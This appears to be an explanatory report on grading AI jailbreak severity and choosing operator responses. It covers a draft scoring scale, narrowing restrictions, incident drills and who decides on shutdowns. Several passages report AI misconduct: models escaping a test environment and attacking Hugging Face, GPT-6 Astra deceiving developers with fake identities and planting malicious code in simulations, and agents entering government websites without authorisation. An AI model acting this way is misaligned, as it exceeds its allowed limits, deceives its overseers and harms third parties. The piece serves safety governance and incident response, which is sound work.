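Anthropic's draft severity scale could help an operator decide how strongly to respond to a jailbreak. Anthropic first proposed it on 30 June 2026, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic determines the severity level by adding up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

A jailbreak scores highest for capability gain if its output matches a human expert's work or greatly speeds up experts. It scores lower if most of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to find the useful part. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. A jailbreak gets full marks for discoverability if it has been published and none if a trusted researcher keeps it secret.

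Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had let a model discover the flaw before any other tool could, it would have scored well above zero. The same jailbreak would be level 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Reviewers might raise a jailbreak's level if it is narrow but has exposed one critical flaw in common software, if no quick fix exists, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak. This protects against underrating a danger. But because reviewers can't lower a level, overrating a danger could lead to an unnecessarily broad response.

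In September OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed one modelled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Much like Anthropic's draft, it covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It is still a proposal that no company or government has to follow.

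For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It hasn't published a response for each level. An operator could use something like this:

| Level | Possible response |
|---|---|
| 0, Informational | Record the finding and leave the service alone |
| 1, Low | Add the technique to the next round of classifier training |
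| 2, Medium | Block the technique within days and accept some extra false positives |
| 3, High | Block the whole subject for unvetted users within hours, then narrow the block |
| 4, Critical | Withdraw the capability, or the model if necessary, from everyone except approved critical users until a fix passes testing |

Two jailbreaks with the same total can call for different measures, so the level alone is a crude guide. For example, a secret technique that finds one extremely dangerous kind of flaw needs a strong but narrow block, while a public technique that gives modest help with many kinds of attack needs a wider block, and sooner. Breadth should mainly determine how wide the restriction is, while ease and discoverability should determine how quickly the operator acts. The scale also doesn't measure how much a restriction would harm legitimate users, which an operator needs to know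 before choosing a shutdown.

Someone also has to report a jailbreak before anyone can grade it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes Anthropic's reporting programme as unusually open. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish after agreeing on the timing, and may warn other companies about the same technique. But Anthropic doesn't pay them, and the programme covers only cybersecurity. Most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

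### Starting broad and narrowing later

An operator can reduce the legitimate use lost to a broad restriction by narrowing it as evidence arrives. Anthropic cut back Fable's biology block in this way about two months after launch. In a security incident, the operator might reopen the model to vetted customers on the second day, then to everyone for subjects unrelated to the danger, and finally to a small random share of requests on the affected subject. Each step restores some legitimate use and tests the fix on a limited group.

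OpenAI did something similar with its own research after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its network controls, monitoring and alignment training. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but held back some larger training runs until it had set higher safety and security requirements for them. It restarted a large run on 28 August. Some smaller experiments were still on hold when it published the account on 1 September.

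Starting with a broad restriction is a good plan only if the operator later narrows it. In the 30-day example, shutting down first saves 70 compared with running until the fix is ready. Leaving the shutdown in place once the fix is ready wastes 3.5 a day, so a 20-day delay cancels the benefit.

Temporary limits can easily last too long. If an operator lifts one and an attack follows, the mistake is obvious, but nobody sees the research that blocked users never did. Users who expect a refusal also stop asking, so the operator loses the evidence it needs to judge the limit. Organisations outside the United States, for example, were still waiting for access to Mythos more than two months after the government withdrew its June order. There may have been good security reasons for the delay, but neither Anthropic nor the government had announced an end date.

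If a restriction expires after seven days unless a named manager renews it and gives a reason in writing, somebody has to justify continuing to block legitimate use. Automatic expiry is too risky for a severe danger, because an overworked team might miss the renewal deadline. A compulsory review is safer in that case, and it could include a sample of blocked requests to estimate how much legitimate use the restriction still stops.

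### GPT-6.1 Astra and the cryptography findings

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra entirely because the model was more deceptive and more likely to exceed its instructions. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks. An agent can show these faults on any topic, so OpenAI could not have prevented them by blocking requests on certain topics.

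Withholding the model also did relatively little harm. Nobody depended on it yet, and customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement between the two versions. OpenAI still risked losing some users, who threatened to move to Anthropic.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the decoy targets that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach 56% of the time. But the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

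OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra with a monitor that can stop unauthorised actions. In ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, users may be able to review a paused action and continue, while in the API the task stops. The company restricted the model people already used more finely than the one it had not released. Withholding an unreleased model causes less disruption, which can justify some of that difference but doesn't make the released model safe.

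Withholding a model from customers also doesn't remove the risk from copies inside the company. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as wanting development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. The pause came less than a month after the August restart. Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so the internal risk did not end when it cancelled the release.

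In the other case, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted information rather than a model. They had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government about them. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) did not announce a pause. It said that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

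This response is narrower than the reported request, but the loss model partly supports it. A leaked attack could do irreversible harm, because anyone who has stored encrypted messages could later read them, and this favours strict control of the findings. But stopping the research would delay the discovery of weaknesses defenders need to know about. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) warned in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

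The companies' approach is harder to defend if the findings are more dangerous than the companies say, or if someone can steal them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the weaknesses. By contrast, independent evaluators could have tested GPT-6.1 Astra without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

### Preparing before an incident

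An operator can choose a better restriction, and apply it faster, if it has prepared the choice in advance. O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-stage process from cybersecurity:

1. In preparation, the operator identifies likely threats, decides which events will trigger a restriction, builds the controls and assigns authority to use them. It also agrees on fallback systems with customers.
2. In monitoring and analysis, staff collect evidence about the model's abilities and use, look for anomalies and pass serious cases to whoever can act.
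3. In execution, the operator applies the restriction, tells regulators and customers, and switches critical users to their fallbacks.
4. In recovery and follow-up, it repairs the model, restores service and revises its plans. If other companies' models are likely to have the same fault, they may need to take part too.

The paper illustrates these stages with an imagined case in which agents attack a small country's government. Journalists discover the attack, and the company's security operations centre, a team that normally works around the clock, sees the story. Its manager alerts the chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting. The company already has a plan for users who extend the model's abilities in dangerous ways, so attendees can quickly agree on lower prompt limits. Staff then contact the safety-critical customers who are not yet on the approved list and help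 them move to other systems.

Rehearsals can reveal which step would cause the most delay. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for models in development. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. But under the procedure that OpenAI described to House Democrats, staff had up to 30 minutes to show that an alert was false before anyone had to pause the activity. The decision could therefore take about 50 times as long as the stop. OpenAI avoids this wait in one case, because its systems automatically halt a training job if they detect that the model has reached the internet.

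A useful drill would cover the whole sequence at an inconvenient time, such as a Friday evening, and use a test account to confirm that every endpoint has applied the restriction. Staff should also practise saving the logs and recording which versions were running before they change anything, because a rollback could erase the evidence they need to build a narrower fix.

It matters who decides because the people who decide don't bear all the losses. In the example, a company might bear only a tenth of the harm, or 2 a day, but half the loss from a shutdown, or 3 a day. It would then keep the model running, and society would lose 20 a day instead of 6. Competition adds to the pressure to keep running. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a pause in some model work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good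 enough for it not to slow down.

Jackson therefore argues that governments should assess new models and decide whether they are safe to release, even though OpenAI probably made the right choice about GPT-6.1 Astra. Officials are biased too, because the public may blame them for an attack but seldom for research that a restriction prevented. A company and its regulator could agree on rules before an incident. The engineer on duty could impose any reversible restriction for 24 hours, only a senior manager could extend it, and nobody responsible for revenue could lift it. These rules would make it easier to stop a model than to restart it, which suits severe dangers. The company could use a simpler process for minor ones.

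The operator should also write down its conditions for restoring service before the pressure to reopen begins. In September OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which gives outsiders nothing to check. It would be better to specify a test and a passing score. In the example with harm of 20 a day, the fix has to stop at least 72.5% of the harm to be better than a shutdown. If it blocks 90 of 100 independent test attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that it would block more than about 83% of similar ones. Because real attackers will adapt, the operator should also set the result at which it will shut the model down again.
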